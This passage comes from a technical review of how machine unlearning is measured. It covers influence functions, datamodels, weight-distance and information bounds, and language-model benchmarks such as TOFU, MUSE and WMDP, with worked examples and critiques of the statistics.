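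The PBRF is also a biased target for comparing unlearning methods. It raises the loss on forgotten examples while keeping the other predictions close to the original model's, which is roughly what SCRUB does. A metric based on influence functions could therefore favour methods like SCRUB over ones that come closer to retraining.

The size of the forget set creates a further difficulty. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of examples, since the effect of removing one may be too small to distinguish from training noise. But Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data, and the warm-start gap grew too, so the approximation is no longer accurate for forget sets of thousands of examples.

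Later work has largely accepted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats the PBRF as the quantity its estimates approximate, and *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) reports that influence functions follow an alternative objective more closely than they follow true retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the classical formula is undefined for typical modern networks, whose Hessians may have no inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

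In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether Deep Perturbation Learning, a technique meant to improve ordinary training, could make a ResNet-18 forget random CIFAR-10 images. The technique makes small changes to training images in directions derived from influence functions. Wu and colleagues first found that the public code computed these directions on cropped and rescaled images but applied them to the raw ones. The code's changes to the labels were also too small to alter their 32-bit values.

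After the researchers corrected the image directions, the method still failed their test for direct deletion with all three random seeds. The perturbations either barely separated the forget loss from the retain loss or badly damaged the model. Even the best results, picked after trying many settings, were further from retraining than SalUn's. The perturbations were little better as aids to unlearning. They preserved accuracy better than ordinary training on retained images with only one of the three seeds. As a starting point for another unlearning method, they worked about as well as a standard starting point that took 47 to 66 seconds less to compute.

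This is indirect evidence about influence functions as a metric. The method has to turn a desired change in the weights into a change in pixels, and there may be no change in pixels that produces the right update. So the method could have failed at that step even if the original estimate was good.

### Scores computed on an unlearned model

The derivation starts from a model at a minimum of the training loss. An unlearned model is rarely at one, and a score computed there can be badly misleading. In the example with four numbers, the predicted effect of the 10 on its own loss is (θ − 10)² ÷ 4:

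| Fit | Predicted effect of the 10 on its own loss |
|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 9 |
| 2 (refitted without the 10) | 16 |
| 10 (matches the 10 perfectly) | 0 |

A lower score doesn't mean less remaining influence. The score depends on the gradient, which is small when the model fits an example well and large when it doesn't. In the running example, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 0.01 on every picture under the original model, but 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 under the retrained one. If lower scores were treated as better, perfect unlearning would therefore look worse than doing nothing, and a model that had learned only the 10 would look best.

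For a model that was not trained on an example, the formula estimates how much the model would change if the example were added to the training data. This is closer to a measure of how much the model could still learn from the example than of how much it retains.

Koh and Liang show that, slightly away from a minimum, a Newton step after changing an example's weight has two parts. One part is the same for every example and arises because the training loss still has a slope. The other depends on the example, and it is the only part the influence formula gives. This is fine for ranking examples, but the omitted part may be large if unlearning has pushed the model far from any minimum. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions there, and the score then depends heavily on how much damping the researcher adds to the Hessian.

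The length of the Newton step on the retain set, computed from the unlearned model, can instead serve as an estimate of how far the model still has to move. In the example, this length is correctly 2 for the original fit and 0 for the refitted one. But a large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example. Its retain-set gradient is then close to zero before unlearning begins, so the original model would pass the test.

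### Datamodels

A *datamodel* also predicts how a model's output would change with different training data, but researchers fit it to the results of real training runs instead of deriving it from one model's curvature. Georgiev and colleagues describe the standard procedure for one example x:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on x, such as its margin.
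3. Use linear regression to give each training example a coefficient, so that the coefficients of the examples in a subset add up to roughly the recorded output. A penalty keeps most coefficients at zero.

A datamodel's prediction for a retrained model's output is its prediction for the full dataset minus the forget set's coefficients. If the margin is defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), the original model in the running example has a margin of 4.60 on all four pictures. For the ordinary picture, an accurate datamodel would have forget-set coefficients that add up to 2.40, which lowers the margin to the retrained model's 2.20. For the unusual picture, they would add up to 6.79, probably mostly from the picture's own coefficient.

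A datamodel avoids the first three parts of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues identified, because its data comes from models trained from scratch in the ordinary way. It can also handle duplicates better than influence functions do. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a photograph, and the model recognises it if at least one copy is present. Removing one copy changes little, so each copy's influence is close to zero, and adding the two influences wrongly predicts that removing both will also change little. A datamodel fitted on random halves of the data would give each copy about half the effect of removing both. The sum is then correct for removing both copies, although each half overstates the effect of removing only one.

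The drawback is the compute needed to train all those models. But the same runs can be used for many forget sets, which makes datamodels more attractive when deletion requests keep coming. Georgiev and colleagues trained on these predictions and scored well on the KL divergence of margins. This is evidence that the predictions are accurate, since training on inaccurate ones would have produced bad models. As a metric, datamodels would suit unlearning methods that don't train on them.

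### Distance between weights

Some papers skip predictions altogether and compare the weights. *Unrolling SGD* names the simplest measure *verification error*, the Euclidean distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a retrained one:

verification error = ‖w(unlearned) − w(retrained)‖

In the example with four numbers, the model's only weight is the fitted value. The verification error is 2 before unlearning, 0.5 after the influence update and 0 after the Newton step.

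*Unrolling SGD* recommends verification error because, under certain assumptions about the randomness in training, a small value also limits many other differences between the models. In real networks, however, listing the same hidden units in a different order can make the weights look far apart without changing the outputs. Retraining with the same starting weights and the same order of examples reduces this problem, but rounding differences in the hardware can still lead to different final weights. Verification error therefore needs a baseline from repeated retraining, just as output distances do.

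The paper also derives *unlearning error*, an estimate of verification error that needs no retrained model. The derivation approximates the training steps with a Taylor series around the starting weights, and the paper finds that the estimate correlates strongly with verification error. Adding a penalty during training to keep the estimate low makes the model easier to unlearn from later.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights can't prove an example was deleted, however close they are to the weights that training without it would give. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A company could therefore replace every batch in its training record that contains the deleted example with a batch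 of other examples that gives nearly the same step. The altered record would show how to reach nearly the same weights without the example, so the company could leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned it. The paper calls this *forging* and demonstrates it on standard models and datasets.

In the example with four numbers, the fit is 4, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average of 3, 4 and 5 is also 4, so the fit alone doesn't show whether the 10 was in the data. Forging isn't always possible, though. A company that had to use only 1, 2 and 3 would be caught, because no weighted average of them equals 4.

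Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that a company should give auditors evidence that it ran the right one. Their argument is convincing when the company has a reason to cheat, but it matters less to researchers who test their own methods against honestly retrained models. A forger chooses batches to imitate particular training steps, and random sampling would almost never pick them all. Comparing the distributions of many unlearned and retrained models could therefore detect a method that did nothing.

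### A bound on remaining information

Golatkar and colleagues take a different approach and calculate an upper limit on the information about the forget set that anyone could extract from the weights. It applies to methods that add random noise. If the noise has a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the limit is

information ≤ ½ × average of (h − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − w′)

Here h is the weights just before noise is added, w′ is the weights of a model retrained with the same random seed, and the average is over seeds. The formula gives half the squared verification error, measured relative to the size of the noise. The result is in *nats*, units of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

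In the example with four numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a bound of 2 nats for the original fit and 0.125 for the influence update. A standard deviation of 10 lowers the bound for the original fit to 0.02 but makes the fit useless. Enough noise lowers the bound for any model, so the bound needs to be read together with the model's accuracy.

The table gives the bounds for the two noise methods on image classifiers, in thousands of nats, with standard deviations over three seeds:

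| Forget set | Fisher noise | Variational noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images, Lacuna-10 | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 3.0 ± 0.5 |
| Whole class, Lacuna-10 | 13.2 ± 2.8 | 12.0 ± 2.9 |
| 100 images, CIFAR-10 | 33.4 ± 16.7 | 21.6 ± 5.2 |
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | 458.1 ± 172.2 | 371.5 ± 51.3 |

A small bound would be very strong evidence of forgetting because it covers every attack on the weights or outputs, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For a simple logistic regression, Golatkar and colleagues got the divergence below 1 nat.

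The bounds for deep networks are much too large to give this kind of assurance. Whether an image was in the training data is a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most 0.69 nats of information, so membership for 100 images contains at most 69 nats. The lowest bound in the table is 3,000 nats, over 40 times as much, so the bound would hold even if an attacker could identify every forgotten image.

A large upper bound on the remaining information does not show that this much remains, because the real amount could be far lower. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation allows for an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and can simulate every possible training run. They suggest studying more realistic attackers instead.

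The bound can help compare noise levels for one method on one forget set. Comparisons between forget sets are harder to interpret because the bound grows with the number of images to forget. Even on a single forget set, the bound can rank methods differently from other metrics. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images, variational noise had the lower average bound, but Fisher noise came much closer to the retrained model's error. With only three seeds and large standard deviations, the difference between the bounds could be due to chance.

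Methods without noise have no finite bound unless they reproduce the retrained weights exactly. Golatkar and colleagues therefore had to compare their methods with the baselines using other metrics, including the time needed to relearn the forgotten images.

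## Measuring forgetting in language models

Most of the metrics described so far suit classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. Forgetting is harder to measure in a language model because the model writes its answer one token at a time.

A correct answer can be worded in many ways. If a document in the forget set contains the phrase "writes historical fiction" about an author, a model that outputs "her novels take place in past centuries" reveals the fact without repeating any of those words.

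The same fact can appear in many documents. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 59.4 out of 100, and the retrained model, trained on a fan wiki but not on the books, scored 28.9. Some of that score may come from accidental overlap in wording, but the wiki also contains many of the same facts as the books.

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) leaves out metrics that need a retrained model, because retraining takes a lot of compute, and metrics that need questions covering the whole forget set, because such questions are hard to write. Many researchers avoid full retraining by fine-tuning an existing model on a small collection of documents and then making it unlearn some of them. Their "retrained model" is a copy of the same base model fine-tuned only on the retain set. Both models share the same pretraining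 on a far larger body of general text, so the comparison covers only what fine-tuning added.

### Forgetting documents and losing knowledge

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning. Fine-grained unlearning removes the influence of particular documents, so the model is allowed to keep any fact it could have learned elsewhere. Open-ended unlearning, which has no definite forget set, removes a whole subject or ability, so a correct answer counts as a failure wherever the model learned it.

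The software framework of Dorna and colleagues covers the three benchmarks they call the most cited and used. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, some of whom a model has to forget. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

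| Benchmark | Main score | Target | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Forget quality | High p-value | Match the retrained model |
| MUSE | Overlap with the true text and answers | As low as possible | No useful answer |
| MUSE | Privacy leakage | Zero | Treat as unseen |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice accuracy | 25% | No useful answer |

TOFU and MUSE set a fine-grained goal, which is to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the specific data in the forget set. WMDP has the more open-ended goal of removing hazardous knowledge, wherever the model learned it. MUSE measures forgetting partly by how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. This doesn't fit the fine-grained goal very well, because a model retrained without the forget set can also get some answers right.

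### Four scores for a single answer

One of TOFU's answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If each word counts as one token, the answer has ten tokens, and only the last two contain the fact.

*Answer probability* is the probability that the model gives to the whole true answer, adjusted for its length of T tokens:

answer probability = P(answer | question)^(1/T) = e^(−mean loss per token)

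Without the adjustment, long answers would always score low. A 20-token answer has a probability of only 0.12 even if every token has 0.9.

Suppose a model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.01 and every other word in the answer 0.99. The answer probability is 0.63, although the model would hardly ever name the right genre in this sentence. Another model that has learned the genre but prefers a different wording might give 0.01 to "predominantly" and 0.99 to every other word, and it would also score 0.63.

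*ROUGE-L* compares the true answer with text that the model generates, usually by *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at each step. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common sequence ÷ words in the true answer

A model that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged scores 0.8, while one that correctly answers just "Historical fiction" scores 0.2. MUSE's test for verbatim copying uses the F1 version, which also penalises extra words, but the wrong answer still scores 0.84 and the correct one 0.33.

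*Exact memorisation* gives the model the question and all the true tokens up to some point, and checks whether its top prediction for the next token is right:

exact memorisation = correct top predictions ÷ T

A model that predicts "Romance" instead of "Historical" but gets the other nine words right scores 0.9. One of those nine is "Fiction", which the model predicts only after it is given "Historical".

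*Extraction strength* measures how much of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest:

extraction strength = 1 − k/T

Here k is the smallest number of true tokens the model must be given as a prefix before greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. The score is 1 if the model needs none. A model that always ends the sentence with "Historical Novels" needs all ten tokens, so it scores 0 even though it reveals the genre.

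All four are still in use. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) both report them.

A score of zero is the right target only if the model is meant to give no useful answer, since a model retrained without the forget set can score well above zero. Maini and colleagues measured ROUGE scores of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and 0.44 for the smaller Phi-1.5 before any fine-tuning on TOFU, when the models could not have learned anything about the dataset's fictional authors. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.87.

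Which method looks best can depend on the target. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with a combined memorisation score, in which higher values mean less knowledge remains. The retrained model scored 0.31. SimNPO, a simplified version of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), scored 0.32, and GradDiff, a mix of gradient ascent and ordinary training like NegGrad+, scored 0.97. GradDiff is far better than SimNPO if more forgetting is always better, but SimNPO is much closer to the retrained model.

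The overall ranking combines memorisation, privacy and general usefulness. SimNPO ranks first with 0.53 and GradDiff last with 0.009. The retrained model scores only 0.58, because the memorisation score still rises when a model forgets more than the retrained model does.

### The truth ratio

For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of the 200 authors. Maini and colleagues found that in a first draft with 50 authors, most were born in the 1970s, and many book titles contained words like "tides" and "shadows". A model could guess such details without having seen them, so the final prompts specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes.

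The *truth ratio* reduces the effect of wording by comparing right and wrong answers that have the same form. For each question, GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer and wrote five versions of it, each with a false fact, such as "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction".

truth ratio = mean answer probability of the wrong answers ÷ answer probability of the paraphrased correct answer

The truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually probable. If the paraphrase has an answer probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers average 0.15, the truth ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. A value below 1 means the paraphrased correct answer is more probable than the wrong answers are on average, even if greedy decoding produces something else.

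"Truth ratio" now refers to several formulas. Dorna and colleagues and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* divide the correct answer's probability by the sum of the correct and wrong answers' probabilities. This version gives 0.80 in the same example and rises with knowledge, whereas the original ratio falls. Dorna and colleagues also attribute to TOFU a version that takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, though the TOFU paper prints the plain ratio. That version gives the same value whether a model strongly prefers the correct answer or prefers a wrong one equally strongly.

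### Forget quality

*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model over all the questions in the forget set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which works as follows:

1. Compute each model's truth ratio on every forget-set question.
2. For every possible cut-off, find the share of each model's ratios that lie below it.
3. Take the largest difference between the two shares. This is the KS statistic, D.
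4. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution.

The p-value is the forget quality, so higher is better. Some papers, such as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), report its base-10 logarithm, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes −2.

In the running example, the three wrong classes can serve as the wrong answers:

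| | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio, example 1 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Truth ratio, example 2 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Truth ratio, example 3 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Truth ratio, example 4 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| KS statistic against the retrained model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Forget quality (p-value) | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

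Model A has a perfect score because the test ignores which ratio belongs to which question. Model B also passes at the usual 5% level, despite a KS statistic of 0.75, because four examples are too few to rule out chance. With 400 examples in the same proportions, model B's p-value would be below 10⁻⁹⁷, and model A's would still be 1.

Forget quality needs only one retrained model. Maini and colleagues chose it partly because the 2023 competition's score requires hundreds of models, which takes too much compute with language models. But with only one unlearned model and one retrained model, the test can't estimate the ε of the formal definition.

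### Why a high p-value is not proof of equality

With n questions for each model, the test finds a significant difference at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √(2/n)

The threshold depends on the size of the forget set, so the same difference can pass on TOFU's smallest task and fail on the others:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest D that passes at the 5% level | p-value if D is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
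| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

With 40 questions, a method can pass even if the shares of truth ratios below some cut-off differ by 30 percentage points. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on this task and called it close to the upper bound of 1. This score is a p-value, and with 40 questions it corresponds to a D of about 0.10. With 400 questions, the same D would give a p-value of about 0.04 and fail.

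A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, either because there is none or because there were too few questions to detect one. To show that two models are nearly equal, a paper would have to state the largest acceptable D and give a confidence interval that stays below it. At least, it should report D and the number of questions next to the p-value.

The test is probably even less sensitive than the table suggests. Maini and colleagues compared three models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, and all six p-values lay between 0.77 and 0.99. If the test's assumptions held, p-values for equivalent models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is probably because the KS test assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. Their ratios therefore tend to rise and fall together, which keeps D small. The test can still detect large differences.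 On the 400-question forget set, comparing a model fine-tuned on all the authors with the retrained model gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹.

A low p-value doesn't show whether the model forgot too little or too much. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the truth ratio can detect both, but this requires looking at the two distributions. In the running example, the original model's ratios all lie below the retrained model's, which indicates under-forgetting.

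Maini and colleagues point out that a model that produces gibberish can also score well, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities and so match the retrained model's truth ratios. They therefore plot forget quality against *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31. In Maini and colleagues' 2024 tests with Llama-2-7B, none of four simple methods got above a p-value of 0.01 on the 40-question task. On larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality were no longer usable.

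*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) classes forget quality as a privacy metric, separate from memorisation metrics such as ROUGE and the truth ratio itself. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* uses it only to choose settings, because just one of its two benchmarks has a retrained model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* finds that forget quality depends heavily on whether the correct answer is given in its original or paraphrased wording.

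*Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines "forget quality" differently, as the relative drop in a worst-case score from a language model acting as judge. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.78, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives 0.50. The best value is 1, which requires a judge's score of zero, so this measure suits the goal of giving no useful answer. A model retrained without the forget set would score below 1 if it sometimes guessed correctly.

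### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

MUSE measures copying by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the true one. It measures knowledge by asking questions about the text. Both scores use ROUGE, and the benchmark treats lower values as better.

Its privacy score is a membership test that compares forgotten passages with unseen ones of the same kind. The attack, Min-K% Prob, scores each passage by its least probable tokens, since a passage from the training data should have fewer very improbable tokens. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack ranks a random passage from one group above a random passage from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack can't tell the groups apart.

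privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

Dividing by the retrained model's AUC adjusts for differences between the two groups of passages that are unrelated to training. On the news articles, Lee and colleagues found an AUC close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one. The score is therefore about −100% before unlearning, 0 if the unlearned model's AUC matches the retrained model's, and at most +113%, when the unlearned model's AUC is 1. Negative scores mean under-forgetting and positive scores mean over-forgetting.

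These signs depend on an unusual convention in which the AUC is in effect the chance that a forgotten passage looks less familiar than an unseen one. A successful membership attack therefore has an AUC near 0 instead of the usual value near 1. Putting an ordinary AUC into the formula reverses the signs. This mistake can be caught by scoring the original model, which should get a clearly negative score.

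The 2024 results on the news articles, now mainly of historical interest, show why no single column is enough:

| Model or method | Copying | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| **Retrained model** | **20.8** | **33.1** | **0%** | **55.0** |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
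| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on retained text | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent has the best leakage score of the three methods only because it destroyed the model. NPO with retained text almost eliminated copying, but it left far more knowledge of the articles than the retrained model has. It also made the passages look suspiciously unfamiliar.

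Leakage scores from different collections aren't directly comparable. The original model scored −99.8% on the news articles but −57.5% on the Harry Potter books, so the same score can represent very different progress on each. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) still uses all four of MUSE's measurements.

### Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP

WMDP's questions have four options. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest score, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Researchers train on related papers and documents as the forget set, rather than on the questions themselves, because the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it. No retrained model exists, since the relevant facts are scattered through the pretraining data.

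The 25% target fits the goal of giving no useful answer, so in the running example model B would meet it and the retrained model would not.

A model that got only 5% right on a test with four options per question would have to recognise the correct options in order to avoid them, so a score far below the 25% expected from guessing is no better than 25%. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the model's answers to rule out wrong options. Small deviations from 25% mean little, because random guessing on a 1,000-question test gives a score between 22.3% and 27.7% about 95% of the time.

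In the original 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy fell much more on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the forgotten ones, and an overall MMLU score can easily hide such losses.

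The public questions leave out the most dangerous information, so they measure a model's knowledge of it only indirectly. To check whether they are a good substitute, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models were about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public ones.

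*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP accuracy with MMLU. The version of WMDP matters when comparing papers, because Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions and Dorna and colleagues report 3,668.

A score near 25% can also mean that the model no longer answers multiple-choice questions properly. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model whose score NPO had lowered to 26%. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When given no options, it wrote gibberish. A model can also pick the wrong letter but still reveal dangerous information in its explanation. Li and colleagues themselves say that accuracy doesn't show whether the knowledge has gone completely.

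### Scoring many sampled answers

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, but deployed chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. An answer that greedy decoding never produces may still appear if people ask the question often enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) instead scores a large sample of answers to each question, usually 1,024.

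One method samples 1,024 answers from the model and labels each by whether it leaks the fact to be forgotten. It then uses the number of leaks to calculate an upper bound on the true leak rate that holds with 99% confidence. Even when none of the answers leaks the fact, the bound is 0.45%, or about one answer in 220. Getting the bound below 0.45% requires more samples.

For scores between 0 and 1, such as ROUGE, they bound the chance that an answer scores above a chosen level x:

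bound = share of sampled answers scoring above x + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error, set at 1%. With 1,024 answers, the added margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound can't be lower than that.

They applied the leak-rate bound to a version of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten everything, but for 38% of the questions the bound was above 10%. The margin of error can't explain this, because with 1,024 samples the bound passes 10% only when about 80 answers leak. But the experiment had no retrained model for comparison, so some of the leaks could be correct guesses.

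For quick comparisons during development, Scholten and colleagues propose the mean score plus twice the standard deviation. Suppose one model gets a ROUGE score of 0.19 on every answer, while another gets 1.0 on a tenth of its answers and 0.1 on the rest. Both average 0.19, but their combined scores are 0.19 and 0.73. The combined score suits cases where leaking a single answer, such as a password, does serious harm.

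Reisizadeh and colleagues measure what someone could extract in k attempts. Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the highest score among k sampled answers. If each answer has an independent chance p of leaking,

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A leak rate of 1% then gives a 72% chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts.

On TOFU, they used a second model to judge whether each answer implied the true one, because ROUGE can give a high score to a sentence with the wrong fact. The table shows leak@k for Llama-3.2-1B, estimated from 200 answers per question:

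| Model or method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| **Retrained model** | **0.169** | **0.447** | **0.622** |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

A score that rises with more attempts does not by itself show that a model still knows the answers, because the retrained model, which never saw them, also reaches 0.622. Many questions, such as those about an author's genre, have only a few plausible answers, so 128 guesses will often include the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the rising scores as evidence that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. This is partly right for NPO, which leaks more than the retrained model at every number of attempts.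 BLUR-NPO stays below the retrained model throughout, so its rising score is not evidence of remaining knowledge.

RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, looks for leaking answers during training and adds them to the forget set. It almost eliminates leaks, which is excellent if the model must never state the facts. However, it matches a retrained model less closely than any other method in the table, because the unlearned model avoids correct guesses that a model trained without the data would make. The method also selects its training data with the same kind of score that is later used to evaluate it.

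Scholten and colleagues designed the entropy penalty to make leaks rarer by making the model's answers less varied. In this later test, NPO with the penalty leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

The number of attempts can change which method looks best. With one attempt, NPO is closer to the retrained model than BLUR-NPO is, but with 128 attempts BLUR-NPO is closer. The sampling settings also matter. The results in the table come from sampling the model's full probability distribution. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the few most probable tokens at each step, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of attempts. Sampling-based scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings and number of attempts.

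## Testing whether the metric itself works

A metric should at least give different values to models trained on the forget set and models trained without it. Researchers can test this by training models of both kinds, computing the metric on each, and checking how well the values separate the two groups. A metric that fails this test provides little evidence about whether an unlearned model has forgotten the set.

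The usual measure of separation is the AUC. MUSE uses it to compare groups of passages, while in this control it compares groups of models. Suppose three models that saw the data score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on a metric, and three that never saw it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a model from the first group with one from the second, and the model that saw the data scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

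### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues ran this control on 12 metrics, using a small Llama model and the TOFU task with 400 questions to forget. They trained 30 models with the facts about the forget-set authors and 30 without those facts, and varied the training text so that a metric couldn't pass just by detecting familiar wording. Of the models with the facts, a third learned them from the original answers, a third from reworded answers and a third from biographies. The other 30 models all trained on the retain set. A third of these also trained on the forget-set questions with wrong answers, and another third also trained on biographies of real celebrities.

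The table gives the AUC for seven of the metrics. The last two columns come from stress tests described below, and 1 is the best score in every column.

| Metric | Separation (AUC) | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
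| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Taking one model from each group of 30 gives 900 possible pairs. ROUGE puts about 189 of them in the wrong order, and the truth ratio about 45. The varied training text probably explains much of this difference, because wording affects ROUGE more than the truth ratio. A model that learned a fact from a biography may word it differently from the reference answer, which lowers its ROUGE score. A model trained on a wrong answer can still reproduce the rest of the sentence, which raises its score.

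The order of the top few metrics is uncertain. Even if the 60 models were independent samples, an AUC of 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the differences between the first three rows.

The control also leaves out the hardest cases, because none of the 60 models has been through unlearning. If gradient ascent had left a model producing gibberish, its answer probability would be very low, and the metric would classify it as a model that never saw the data. A high AUC therefore shows that a metric can detect intact knowledge, but not that it can distinguish forgetting from damage or measure partial forgetting accurately.

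### Stability under quantization and relearning

The stress tests of Dorna and colleagues cover some of this gap with about 400 unlearned models. They ask whether a metric's verdict of "forgotten" survives a change to the model. One change is *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits and adds no information about the forget set. If a knowledge score rises afterwards, the model probably still held something that the metric had missed. The other is *relearning*, a short period of training on the forget set. Any model's score will rise then, so the test compares the rise with that of a retrained model. In both formulas, the score is higher when the model appears to know more, and values above 1 count as 1:

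quantization stability = score before ÷ score after

relearning stability = rise in the retrained model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score

Taken literally, the labels in Dorna and colleagues' quantization formula invert the intended ratio, so a model would get the maximum score whenever the knowledge came back. Their plots and explanations show which ratio they intended.

The overall score combines separation and stability, and extraction strength has the best one, 0.85. The truth ratio separates the groups best but does poorly under relearning. A good stability score means little by itself, since a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable. The probability of a paraphrased answer has the best relearning score in the table but the worst separation.

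Relearning stability can also be low because the unlearned model started from a lower score, not because it kept knowledge of the forget set. Suppose relearning takes a retrained model's score from 0.40 to 0.90 and an over-forgotten model's from 0.10 to 0.90. The stability score is 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 0.63, even though both models end at the same score. The size of the rise alone can't show whether leftover knowledge helped.

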